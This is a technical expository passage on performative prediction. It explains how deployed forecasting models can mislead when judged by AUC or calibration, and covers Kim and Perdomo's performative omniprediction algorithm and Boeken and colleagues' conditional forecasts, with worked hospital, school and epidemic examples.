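In every row, the new policy treats the patients with higher forecasts. The last row is like a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from the others, so the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility affects how to interpret studies such as Wong and colleagues' evaluation of a widely used sepsis model in hospital patients. A low AUC there could mean that the model is poor, or that doctors used its warnings well.

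The table can reveal harm because it compares data from two policies, which a calibration test on one set of records does not do. The comparison depends on knowing that nothing else changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation.

To see how large the effect could be, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after a model's introduction for about 4,600 combinations of assumptions. They varied the size of the groups, the old policy, the difference in risk between the groups, and the effect of the treatment in each group. The treatment multiplied the odds of the event in the first group by between 0.4 and 2.5, which they regard as a reasonable range. The AUC stayed the same or rose in about half of the combinations. Even when they kept only treatments that help on average, some harmful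 models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and this did not require the two groups to respond very differently to treatment. When the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, the AUC could rise or fall. The calculation used no patient data, so it shows that ordinary treatment effects can produce the problem, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

### A model that is calibrated before and after

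Theorem 10 in the same paper concerns a model that was calibrated on data from before its introduction and is still calibrated afterwards. For each group, either the new policy treats patients as the old one did or the treatment has no effect on them. The two groups have different forecasts, so calibration means that each forecast equals its group's event rate, both before and after the model's introduction. Each group's event rate therefore stays the same. The change in that rate is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of the treatment, so one of these must be zero. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

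Example C is consistent with the theorem, even though the forecast of 0.2 is calibrated and the hospital loses 500 patients whom it could have saved. The reason depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, 70% of past patients survived, so 0.2 was not calibrated on the old records and the theorem doesn't apply. If it used to treat no one, 20% survived before and 20% survive now. The forecast was calibrated both times and changed nothing, as the theorem's reasoning implies. In that case it did no harm by van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, which compares the new policy with the old one. It was still much worse than a forecast of 0.7, which would have led the doctors to begin treating.

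Retraining can hide harm, as the radiotherapy model shows. The retrained model learnt from data collected after the centre had stopped treating fast tumours, and its use leaves that policy in place. It is therefore calibrated before and after deployment, and the theorem correctly implies that deploying it changed nothing. The harm happened earlier, when the centre stopped treating fast tumours and survival among those patients was 20% instead of the forecast 40%. That calibration error was the only sign of harm in the records of the model's use, and retraining removed it.

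The theorem assumes a single feature with two values, so each forecast identifies one group of patients. With more features, several groups can share a forecast, and their changes can cancel. Suppose two equally large groups both have a forecast of 0.5, and a hospital that used to treat everyone now withholds treatment at this forecast. If survival falls to 30% in one group and rises to 70% in the other, the model remains calibrated. Testing for multicalibration would reveal the problem if the collection of tests included those groups. If the model is calibrated both before and after the policy change and the patients stay the same, the total number of survivors cannot have changed, because the average outcome equals the average forecast in both periods.

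The assumption of a constant past policy matters more for interpreting the AUC. If doctors used to treat about half of each group, a new policy of treating only the group with the higher forecast changes the care of both groups. If the treatment helps everyone, the group with the higher forecast gains, the other group loses, and the AUC rises. Most hospitals are presumably closer to this case than to treating everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such past policies, and features with more than two values, to future work.

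### The decision rule

Harm results from a forecast together with a rule for acting on it, and van Amsterdam and colleagues define it that way. In example C, the doctors withheld a treatment that works, and under a better rule they would have given it. But a better rule needs information that the forecast doesn't contain. The calibrated forecast of 0.2 is the chance of survival when doctors respond to the forecast by withholding treatment. A doctor could easily mistake it for the chance of survival with treatment.

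A better rule can also make calibration impossible. Suppose the doctors instead treated patients with forecasts below 0.5, as they might with patients at high risk of a heart attack. The chance of survival would then be 0.7 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.2 for the rest. This is the reaction function of example B, which has no fixed point. A forecast of 0.2 would lead to treatment, and 70% of the patients would survive. The forecast would be wrong by 50 percentage points, but 500 more of every 1,000 patients would live than when the same forecast was calibrated.

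The doctors' rule in example C resembles real practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score, a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer. Doctors use scores like this to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect the treatment to be futile. They may often be right. But a low survival forecast is evidence of futility only if it describes patients who received the treatment, and even then the doctors would need to know how the same patients would do without it.

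The same problem can affect whole groups of people. If a hospital gave one group worse care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them. If clinicians then withhold effective treatment because of that prediction, the group will continue to do badly. Fybish and Susnjak warn that such feedback loops entrench bias against marginalised groups. Multicalibration checks each group separately, but it doesn't prevent this, because the forecasts for the disadvantaged group correctly predict the results of worse care.

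So the forecaster can't leave responsibility for harm entirely to whoever uses the forecast. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that developers, users, regulators and policymakers all acquire new responsibilities when predictions shape outcomes. They add that research on algorithmic fairness has paid little attention to the problem.

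### Monitoring

Hospitals that keep checking their models may still miss the harm, because many proposals for such checks look at predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests of whether a model's performance has stayed within an acceptable margin of its level before introduction, or has fallen below a fixed threshold. In the radiotherapy example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so a model that met the standard at the start would pass both tests while more patients died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring in the US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles centres mostly on predictive performance, and that the European Medicines Agency recommends monitoring only that.

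*Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that hospitals track calibration over time and treat calibration error as a primary unit of clinical risk. This would have worked better for radiotherapy, where a calibration check in the first year would have shown survival among patients with fast tumours 20 points below the forecast. But it would also raise an alarm about the hospital whose nurses visit high-risk patients after discharge, where the return rate was 25% instead of the forecast 60% because the visits worked. A calibration error after a model's introduction is a good reason to look into what changed. Judging whether the change was for the better also requires knowing what the event is, what the forecast rate would have been under the old policy, and what else happened that year.

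Feng and colleagues (2023) reach a related conclusion in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. They simulated six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three measures with one of two data sources, and found that some were better than others. Their main point is that a hospital has to decide which causal question it is asking before it can choose a procedure.

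Monitoring can also miss improvements in a treatment when a forecast keeps patients from receiving it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, a group that includes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then worsen because they never get the machine. If the machines later improve enough to help these patients, the hospital's data won't show it. Likewise, in example C, the treatment could become twice as effective without changing any records at a hospital that publishes 0.2.

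*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests partial remedies. Developers could give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and could learn from cases where doctors had no access to the prediction or treated the patient despite it. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with a forecast of 0.2, doctors treat 50 anyway. About 35 of the 50 survive, compared with 190 of the other 950, which suggests that the treatment works. But the doctors may have chosen the 50 strongest patients, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit. And if everyone at a hospital follows the threshold, it has no such cases to learn from.

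Van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather hospitals monitored changes in treatment and patient outcomes. Even this can mislead if other policies change at the same time, so they prefer randomised trials that compare care with and without the model.

### Choosing between fixed points

The last objection is that a forecaster who finds two calibrated forecasts can publish the better one. In example C, she clearly should do so. Publishing 0.7 is not dishonest, because 0.7 would be as accurate if the hospital published it as 0.2 would be if the hospital published that instead.

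To do this she has to know that the other fixed point exists, and she can't learn that from the hospital's own records. Neither retraining nor minimizing squared error will lead her to it, and a hospital that paid her for accuracy would reward the worse choice.

She also needs a view about which outcome is better. This is easy when the outcome is survival, but harder for house prices or an election, where people disagree about what should happen. Fybish and Susnjak raise the question of where a model should steer people. Calibration doesn't determine the answer here, because every option is a calibrated forecast, and a forecaster who ignores the question still ends up at one fixed point or the other.

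Often there is no better fixed point. In example A the only one is 3/7, and about 43% of the students drop out. If the school published a forecast of 1, it would give every student all the help it has, and only 20% would drop out. But the forecast would be wrong by 80 percentage points, and the school would probably soon stop believing the forecasts, so this is not a serious policy. The school could get the same result by giving every student full help and publishing an accurate forecast of 0.2.

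Whether the school should give full help depends on the cost. Suppose the cost is proportional to the amount of help. Full help prevents an average of 0.4 dropouts per student, so it is worth giving if preventing one dropout is worth more than 2.5 times the cost of full help for one student. If preventing a dropout is worth less than that, the school should give no help. The amount of help the school gives under the calibrated forecast of 3/7 is never better than both of these options.

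## Learning one model that serves many goals

The hospital in example C can't learn from its own records that a forecast of 0.7 would be as accurate as the 0.2 it publishes and would save 500 more patients in every 1,000. It could work out both from a table of the two survival rates, 20% without the treatment and 70% with it, and then choose the forecast that best served its goal. Kim and Perdomo study how to learn such a table for many kinds of people at once, before anyone has decided what goal it will serve.

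Minimising performative risk has two problems. The minimum is hard to find without strong assumptions about how predictions affect the data, and the forecaster has to choose one loss at the start, though different losses can call for very different models. For example, let y = 1 if a student graduates and y = 0 if not. If the loss is squared error, the best model is the most accurate one, however many students graduate. If the loss is 1 − y, the best model is the one that gets the most students to graduate, even if its predictions are inaccurate. A district that trained a model for one of these goals and then switched to the other would have to train a new one.

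### The response model and the tutoring table

Kim and Perdomo write p\*(x, d) for the probability that the event happens to a person with features x if the decision is d. (They use a different letter for the decision.) The decision can be a label, a treatment or a published forecast, but must come from a finite list. The reaction function g(p) is the special case in which everyone is alike and the decision is a forecast. As elsewhere under outcome performativity, the decision changes the outcome but not the features.

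A loss ℓ(x, d, y) gives the cost of outcome y for a person with features x who received decision d. For any loss, the best decision for that person is the d that minimises

p\*(x, d) ℓ(x, d, 1) + (1 − p\*(x, d)) ℓ(x, d, 0).

One comparison across the list is enough, because the formula already accounts for each decision's own effect on the outcome. This avoids Morgenstern's regress, in which each decision changes the outcome and the new outcome might call for a different decision.

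Suppose a school labels each student "at risk" or "on track" and tutors those it labels at risk. Student A graduates with probability 0.8 if the school labels her at risk and 0.5 if it doesn't. For student B, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.90. An "at risk" label is correct if the student fails to graduate, and an "on track" label is correct if the student graduates. The last column below subtracts 0.1 for tutoring, so tutoring ten students counts the same as losing one graduate.

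| Student and label | Chance of graduating | Chance that the label is correct | Graduation less cost of tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at risk | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A, on track | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, at risk | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| B, on track | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each goal calls for a different pair of labels. To maximize accuracy, both students should be labeled on track. To maximize graduation alone, both should be labeled at risk. If the goal also counts a tutoring cost of 0.1, A should be labeled at risk and B on track. Accuracy therefore conflicts with the other two goals over A's label, and graduation alone conflicts with the other two over B's.

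In a school with 500 students like A and 500 like B, the three choices have these results:

| Who gets tutoring | Correct labels | Graduates | Graduates less 0.1 per student tutored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Only students like A | 550 | 850 | 800 |
| Everyone | 140 | 860 | 760 |

When the school chooses the most accurate labels, 160 fewer students graduate than if it tutored everyone. Choosing labels for accuracy will similarly reduce graduations wherever tutoring works well. An "at risk" label is correct only if the tutoring fails, so a school that wanted accurate labels would avoid giving that label to the students whom tutoring helps most.

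The school can also change its goal without collecting new data. Tutoring raises A's chance by 0.30 and B's by 0.02. The school should tutor everyone if the cost is below 0.02, only students like A if it is between 0.02 and 0.30, and nobody if it is above 0.30.

An ordinary forecast gives one number for each student, the chance of graduating under current practice, so it fills in only one of the student's two rows. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a paper on how people learn from AI predictions, shows with an example why a forecaster can't work out the other row from that number. The outcome is a known feature plus the treatment times its effect, plus noise. Treatment has added 1 to the average outcome if the average past treatment was 1 and the effect is +1, and also if the average past treatment was −1 and the effect is −1. The same predictor is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but more treatment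 helps in the first and does harm in the second. Someone who knows what treatment people used to get can tell the cases apart. For banks whose high risk scores lead to higher interest rates, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting the risk of default at each rate, which fills in the whole table.

### Omniprediction when decisions have no effect

When decisions cannot affect the event, one probability is enough for every goal. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Someone who wants the lowest expected squared error should forecast 0.3, and someone who wants the lowest expected absolute error should forecast 0. Someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take the umbrella, because 0.3 is more than one fifth. All three can use the same probability, so the forecaster doesn't need to know their goals.

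However, true probabilities are usually too complicated to learn. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a weaker aim. A forecast is an omnipredictor for a collection of losses and a class of rival rules if, for every loss in the collection, people who take the best action according to the forecast do nearly as well as they would under any rule in the class. Suppose the event has a 20% chance in one group and a 40% chance in another of the same size, and every rival rule treats the two groups alike. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone is then an omnipredictor, although wrong for both groups. According to *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026), moving an omnipredictor part of the way towards the true probabilities never breaks the guarantee.

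The 2021 paper showed that multicalibration is enough to make a forecast an omnipredictor for every convex loss that doesn't change too sharply with the action. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts that later researchers replaced multicalibration with two weaker conditions, ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy here means that the forecasts are right on average among the people for whom a rival rule takes a given action.

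*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains why calibration and multiaccuracy suffice, using two lemmas that compare real outcomes with coin flips that follow the forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, any action that depends only on the forecast has the same average loss on the coin flips as on the real outcomes. If they are multiaccurate, the same is true of the rival rules in the class. Choosing the best action according to the forecast minimizes average loss on the coin flips, so no rule in the class can do better on the real outcomes.

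### The performative omnipredictor

Kim and Perdomo carry this idea over to decisions that do have effects. Their predictor p̃(x, d) is a model of the response function p\*, with one probability for each kind of person and each decision. For a loss ℓ, let f̃(x) be the decision that would be best for a person with features x if the model were true. Then p̃ is a performative omnipredictor for a collection of losses L and a class of rival decision rules H, to within ε, if for every loss ℓ in L

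E[ℓ(x, f̃(x), y)] ≤ min E[ℓ(x, h(x), y)] + ε,

where the minimum is over the rules h in H. On the left, y is the outcome that follows the decision f̃(x), and on the right it is the outcome that follows h(x). The definition therefore judges each rule on the outcomes it would itself produce, as performative optimality requires.

This requires more than omniprediction without feedback, because goals can now be opposites. A loss of 1 − y favours decisions that make the event happen, while a loss of y favours decisions that prevent it. A single p̃ has to give a near-best rule for each. The true response function p\* does this for any collection of losses, but it may be too complicated to learn.

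Kim and Perdomo show that a standard statistical model can fail to guide decisions even when it is fitted to the results of decisions made at random. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of student and two teaching programmes. One kind succeeds with probability 0.8 in the first programme and 0.2 in the second, and the other kind has these probabilities reversed. (In their notation, the kind x and the programme d are each +1 or −1, and the probability of success is ½ + βxd, with β = 0.3 here.) If the school assigns programmes at random, half of each kind of student succeed, and so do half the students in each programme. A logistic regression with one weight for the kind of student and another for the programme therefore estimates 0.5 for everybody, which doesn't help the school choose a programme. Adding a term for the combination of kind and programme solves the problem here, but in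 general the forecaster doesn't know which terms to add.

### Matching reality on a limited set of tests

Kim and Perdomo solve this by requiring only that the model pass certain tests, in the spirit of outcome indistinguishability. For each loss and each rival rule, the rule's average loss according to the model must be within ε of its actual average loss. The same must hold for the rule f̃ that is best according to the model under each loss.

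A model that passes is a performative omnipredictor to within 2ε. The proof takes three steps for any loss and any rival h:

- The real loss of f̃ is at most its loss according to the model plus ε, by the test on f̃.
- According to the model, the loss of f̃ is no higher than the loss of h, because f̃ is the best rule if the model is true.
- The loss of h according to the model is at most its real loss plus ε, by the test on h.

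So the real loss of f̃ is at most the real loss of h plus 2ε. The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be close to the truth for any particular person.

The algorithm that finds such a model, POI-Boost, works by repeated correction. With losses between 0 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. Set the estimate to ½ for every kind of person and every decision.
2. Look for a loss, and a rule from H or the model's own best rule for that loss, where the model's average loss and the real one differ by ε or more.
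3. If there is one, go to each person's estimate for the decision which that rule makes. Move it by ε times the difference that the event makes to the loss, in the direction that closes the gap, and keep it between 0 and 1. Leave the estimates for other decisions alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such gap remains.

(The paper's own listing of the algorithm has the sign of the step reversed, but its proof needs the direction given here.)

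Suppose a forecaster runs this on the tutoring example with ε = 0.05, the loss 1 − y, and equal numbers of A and B students. The rival rules are to tutor everyone, nobody, only A students or only B students, which lead to graduation rates of 86%, 70%, 85% and 71%. The first two rules need 11 updates between them, after which the model gives every student, A or B, a 0.85 chance of graduating with tutoring and a 0.70 chance without. It therefore predicts a 77.5% graduation rate from tutoring only A students. The true rate is 85%, so the forecaster makes another update. The rule of tutoring only B students requires one more.

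| Student and label | Truth | Model after two rules | Model after all four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at risk | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A, on track | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B, at risk | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B, on track | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The final model is wrong by between 10 and 15 percentage points in every row. But it puts the gain from tutoring at 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so it leads to the right labels both for graduation and for graduation with a tutoring cost of 0.1. (The cost adds the same amount to the real loss and the model's loss, so it creates no new gaps.)

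The goal of accuracy does create new gaps between what the model implies and what happens. If the school tutors only A students, the model implies that 57.5% of the labels will be wrong, but only 45% will be. The next updates would lower the estimate for tutored A students and raise the estimate for untutored B students, both towards the truth. In general, with more goals and rivals on the list, the model can be wrong in fewer ways.

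The algorithm must stop because each update lowers the model's total error by at least ε². This total is the squared difference between the model's estimates and p\*, summed over the possible decisions and averaged over people, so it can't exceed the number of decisions. Individual estimates can still get worse, as the one for tutored A students did. With two decisions and ε = 0.05, there can be at most 800 updates, and the example needed 13.

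### Three theorems

Theorem 1 bounds the size of the model, measured by the number of elementary operations needed to compute it. If each loss and each rival rule takes at most s operations, there is a performative omnipredictor whose size is at most a polynomial in s and the number of decisions, divided by ε². The bound doesn't depend on how complicated people's real responses are, because the algorithm builds the model as a series of corrections, and each correction requires computing only a loss and a rule.

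The model could still become enormous, because its own best rule depends on the estimates for every decision. With k decisions, a careless implementation would call the previous version of the model k times, each of those calls would call the version before it k times, and so on. After 13 updates with two decisions, one student could require 8,192 calls. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by computing the estimates for all the decisions together and passing them from one update to the next.

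Theorem 2 is about data. The forecaster needs to know the real loss of every rival rule, and the obvious way to find out is to try each rule on a separate group of people. Kim and Perdomo use one randomised trial instead. Suppose the school labels its 1,000 students at random:

| | Students | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A, at risk | 250 | 200 |
| A, on track | 250 | 125 |
| B, at risk | 250 | 230 |
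| B, on track | 250 | 225 |

To assess the rule that tutors only A students, the forecaster keeps the students whose random label matches it. They are in the first and last rows, and 425 of the 500, or 85%, graduated. The other two rows give the result of tutoring only B students. She can reuse the same records for every other rule and every other loss.

For this step, with two decisions, ten losses, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 41,000 students if there are 1,000 rival rules. A million rules would need only about 63,000, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Testing the model's own best rules takes far more data. Those rules change as the model changes, so the analysis uses fresh data in each round, which adds a term proportional to 1/ε⁴. In the same example, that term is more than 11 million students, times a constant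 that the paper doesn't work out. No school district could meet this requirement, but Kim and Perdomo say they were not trying for the tightest bounds, and the true requirement may be much lower.

The theorem also bounds POI-Boost's running time. Searching for a rule that fails a test is a standard problem called cost-sensitive classification, in which each label has a penalty for each person and the task is to find a rule with a low total penalty. The problem is hard in the worst case, but software often solves it in practice. Given an efficient program for it, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses and much more slowly with the number of rival rules.

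Theorem 3 allows the population to change. Suppose the school uses the cruder model, with 0.85 for tutored students and 0.70 for the rest. If tutoring costs 0.1 per student, the model recommends tutoring everyone, and in a school with equal numbers of A and B students this is better than tutoring nobody. In another school, where 90% of the students are like B, the model still recommends tutoring everyone, but this raises the graduation rate only from 86% to 90.8%, a gain of 0.048 per student, which is less than the cost. The model passed its tests only because its errors for A and B cancelled in the first school.

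To prevent this, the forecaster lists in advance the populations she wants to cover and describes each one by weights. In the second school, each B student counts 1.8 times as much as in the first and each A student 0.2 times. She then adds the weighted versions of every loss to the tests. The resulting model is an omnipredictor in every listed population and any mixture of them, and its users don't need to know which population they have. But the bound on the model's size grows with the square of the largest weight. Covering a group that makes up 5% of the students as its own population requires a weight of 20, which makes the bound 400 times as high. *Panprediction* (2025) does something similar for forecasts without feedback, with tests that apply within each of many subgroups as well as for many losses.

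Theorem 3 covers changes in who the students are, but not in how they respond. If the second school has worse tutors, its B students may have a different p\*, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also does not cover changes that the predictions cause in people's features.

### Why this gives optimality when online calibration gives stability

A forecaster who uses Perdomo's method publishes a forecast, sees the outcome, and corrects her model. All her data come from people who received her own forecasts, so she can only compare a rival model with hers on those people. Her model is stable if no rival does better on them. A forecaster with randomised decisions also has data on people who received the decisions a rival would have led to, so she can estimate how well the rival would have done if she had used it instead.

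*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction for forecasts made one at a time. Its method's guarantee holds even if earlier forecasts influence both the outcomes and the features of the people who come next. But the guarantee compares the forecaster with rivals on the sequence that her own forecasts led to. The paper describes this as an online version of performative stability and leaves online performative omniprediction to future work.

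Kim and Perdomo require randomised data but no assumption about the shape of the response. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) notes that most research on performative prediction has pursued stability, and that optimality usually needs much stricter conditions, such as assumptions that make the performative risk convex. In Kim and Perdomo's setting, p\* can jump anywhere, as the reaction functions do in examples B and C.

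However, an optimal forecast is only as good as the loss it minimizes. Suppose the hospital in example C knows p\* and chooses a forecast from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If it wants the lowest squared error, the best forecast is still the harmful 0.2. If it wants the most survivors, any forecast of 0.5 or more will do, including a forecast of 1, which is 30 percentage points too high. If it uses the loss 1 − y plus a tenth of the squared error, the best forecast is 0.7, the better of the two calibrated ones. All three answers come from the same table, so a hospital can compare the consequences of different goals before committing to one. This is probably the main practical advantage of the approach.

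### Limits and later extensions

The trial has to give some people the wrong decision. When the school labels students at random, it withholds tutoring from 250 students like A, and about 75 of them who would have graduated with tutoring do not. In medicine, an ethics committee might well reject such a trial. Kim and Perdomo note that the decisions need not be equally likely, provided the forecaster knows their probabilities and none is zero. If the school tutored 90% of students like A, only about 15 would fail to graduate for lack of tutoring, but the estimate for untutored students like A would be based on 50 people instead of 250. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn a performative omnipredictor from ordinary records of decisions that teachers and doctors made for their own reasons.

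Banks have a harder version of this problem because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates such a lender, including a case where the model directly affects whether people repay. In that case, training only on accepted applicants was among the worst methods, as was the doubly robust estimator, a standard statistical correction for missing outcomes. The estimator also diverged with repeated retraining. To observe the missing outcomes, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default.

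People may also affect one another, in which case p\*(x, d) is not well defined. In a class of 30 students with two possible labels, there are over a billion ways to label the class, and a student's chance of graduating could in principle be different for each. A trial that labels students at random measures the effect of tutoring when about half of the class gets it, which may differ from the effect when everyone does. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) describes the usual simplifying assumptions, which are that a person is affected only by neighbours or only by people in the same cluster. Researchers may then also summarise everyone else's treatment in a few quantities, such as the share of classmates with tutors. But the best label for one student would then depend on the other students' labels, so the school could no longer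 choose labels one student at a time.

A fixed number of tutors also prevents the school from choosing one label at a time, even if students don't influence one another. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) adds limits of this general kind to omniprediction, but doesn't model how decisions affect outcomes.

In the trial, the number of students needed to assess the rival rules also grows with the square of the number of decisions, so a school choosing among 101 forecasts, from 0% to 100%, would need about 2,500 times as many as one choosing between two labels. Kim and Perdomo considered requiring full calibration of the response model, which would mean separately checking every combination of estimates a person can have. With five decisions and ten possible values for each estimate, there are 100,000 combinations. They propose a weaker condition, decision calibration,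 which groups people only by the decision the model recommends. Together with multiaccuracy, it is enough for every bounded loss that doesn't depend directly on the person's features, although checking it may still take a very long time when there are many decisions.

Kim and Perdomo's theorems cover yes-or-no outcomes, which are simpler to handle than test scores. When y is 0 or 1, the average loss of a decision depends only on the probability of the event. But a school that wants as many students as possible to reach the pass mark needs to know how their scores are spread, not just the average. Kim and Perdomo expect their approach to extend to larger sets of outcomes, but they call the extension technical. Perdomo's own method already handles outcomes that are quantities, but it guarantees only stability. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*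 (2025) covers losses like the pass mark, and two papers from 2026, *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, cover outcomes with several categories. All three assume that decisions don't affect outcomes.

The same is true of recent work on how much data omniprediction needs. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so a forecaster who aims for multicalibration first will use more data than necessary. They also give a direct algorithm whose forecasts are not randomised. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) extends online omniprediction to a wider family of losses. This is difficult partly because some losses jump at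 a threshold, as the umbrella carrier's does at 20%, and the threshold could be anywhere.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a deterministic predictor to pass any reasonably sized finite set of tests. Cutting Kim and Perdomo's larger term from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε² would make it 400 times smaller at ε = 0.05. But the result doesn't transfer directly, because its tests depend on a person's features and a single forecast, whereas the best decision in a response model depends on the estimates for all the decisions.

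Finally, a performative omnipredictor is optimal only relative to the rules in H. If H contains only two rules, tutoring everyone and tutoring nobody, the cruder model passes every test. With a tutoring cost of 0.1, it recommends tutoring all 1,000 students, for a net result of 760, which matches the better of the two rules. Tutoring only the students like A would have given 800, but the tests would not reveal this to the school.

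## Forecasting what would happen under each possible response

Kim and Perdomo's table gives the chance of an event under each possible decision, and they use it to find good decision rules. A forecaster could also publish the table. An epidemiologist who can't give one correct number for the chance of a large outbreak might still be able to say how likely it is if the government orders social distancing, and how likely if it doesn't. A set of forecasts like this, one for each possible response, is a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues worked out when a correct one is sure to exist. Philosophers disagree about whether forecasters should publish such sets instead of a single number.

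### Two forecasts for one epidemic

In Boeken and colleagues' epidemic model, a large outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. As in example B, no single forecast is right if the authorities order distancing only when the forecast passes a threshold. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes two forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and the authorities choose the option with the lower one. They order distancing, there is no large outbreak, and the forecast for distancing is right. The forecast for no distancing is right too, since an outbreak would have happened without it.

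*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a less extreme version, in which the chance of many cases is 80% without an intervention and 25% with one. No single forecast is right here either, but the two conditional forecasts are right whatever the authorities decide.

So the forecaster doesn't have to predict the authorities' decision, but she does have to know the effect of distancing. Her two numbers would still be correct if the authorities lowered their threshold to 0.4 or stopped reading forecasts. In example B, by contrast, the K29 algorithm's forecasts had to move with the school's threshold. A conditional forecast for that school would be a 70% chance of dropping out without tutoring and a 20% chance with it.

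Forecasters sometimes avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that kept to horizons too short for new health measures to make much difference. This works for predicting next week's cases, but a government deciding on distancing probably needs to look further ahead.

### When the forecast has another route to the outcome

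The pair of forecasts is correct because the forecast can change the number of cases only by changing the authorities' decision. Theorem 1 in Boeken and colleagues' paper shows that a forecaster who knows only which things can affect which, and not how strongly or in what way, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if her forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated response.

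Their proof constructs a case in which a second route of influence makes every forecast wrong. To illustrate with the epidemic, suppose the public also reads the two numbers. If either is 25%, people relax, and the chance of many cases is 80% whether or not the authorities order distancing. If neither is 25%, people are careful, and the chance is 25% under both options. A pair that includes 25% is then wrong about the option given that number, and a pair that doesn't is wrong about both. No real public would behave this way, but the forecaster can't rule it out just by knowing that the public reads forecasts.

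Milder versions of this second route do occur. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* notes that people began keeping their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic before government orders took effect. Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025) reports that Friedman and colleagues compared Covid models and attributed the models' overestimates largely to people changing their behaviour after seeing the predictions.

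A correct forecast can exist even if the public reacts to the forecast itself. Suppose that without an order, the chance of many cases falls linearly from 80% when the forecast for that option is 0% to 40% when it is 100%. A forecast of about 57% is then correct. If the chance under each option varies continuously with all the published forecasts, Brouwer's theorem, which was applied to polls in 1954, guarantees at least one correct set of forecasts. But to find one, the forecaster needs to know how the public reacts, which conditional forecasts were supposed to make unnecessary.

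She can also add the public's behaviour to the conditions, because Boeken and colleagues allow the response to consist of several things at once. She would publish four numbers, one for each combination of distancing or no distancing with a careful or a relaxed public. All four could be correct, but a minister can't choose how careful the public will be, so he would have to guess which of the numbers apply.

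### Options that nobody takes

Only one of the two epidemic forecasts can ever be compared with what happens. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every response that has some chance of happening after the forecast is published. It is counterfactually correct if it is right for the responses that have no chance of happening after publication.

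The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, forecasts global temperature under several scenarios for future emissions. The world will follow at most one of them, so later temperatures can't directly test the forecasts for the others. The forecasts may also influence which scenario the world follows. If an alarming forecast for high emissions persuades governments to cut emissions, nobody will find out whether that forecast was accurate.

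The same gap can hide a harmful mistake. Suppose the forecaster in example C tells the doctors that 20% of patients survive without the treatment and 10% with it. The first number is right, but the second should be 70%. The doctors withhold the treatment, 20% of the patients survive, and the hospital's records agree with the forecast every year. The conditional forecast is observationally correct, but 500 more of every 1,000 patients would have lived if the forecast for treatment had also been right. Publishing a forecast for each option therefore prevents harm only if the forecasts for the unused options are good. Boeken points out that a payment based on what happens can't ensure that they are.

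### Asthma patients and unemployed workers

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue for conditional forecasts wherever an institution uses predictions to decide who gets help. They work with two cases simplified from real ones.

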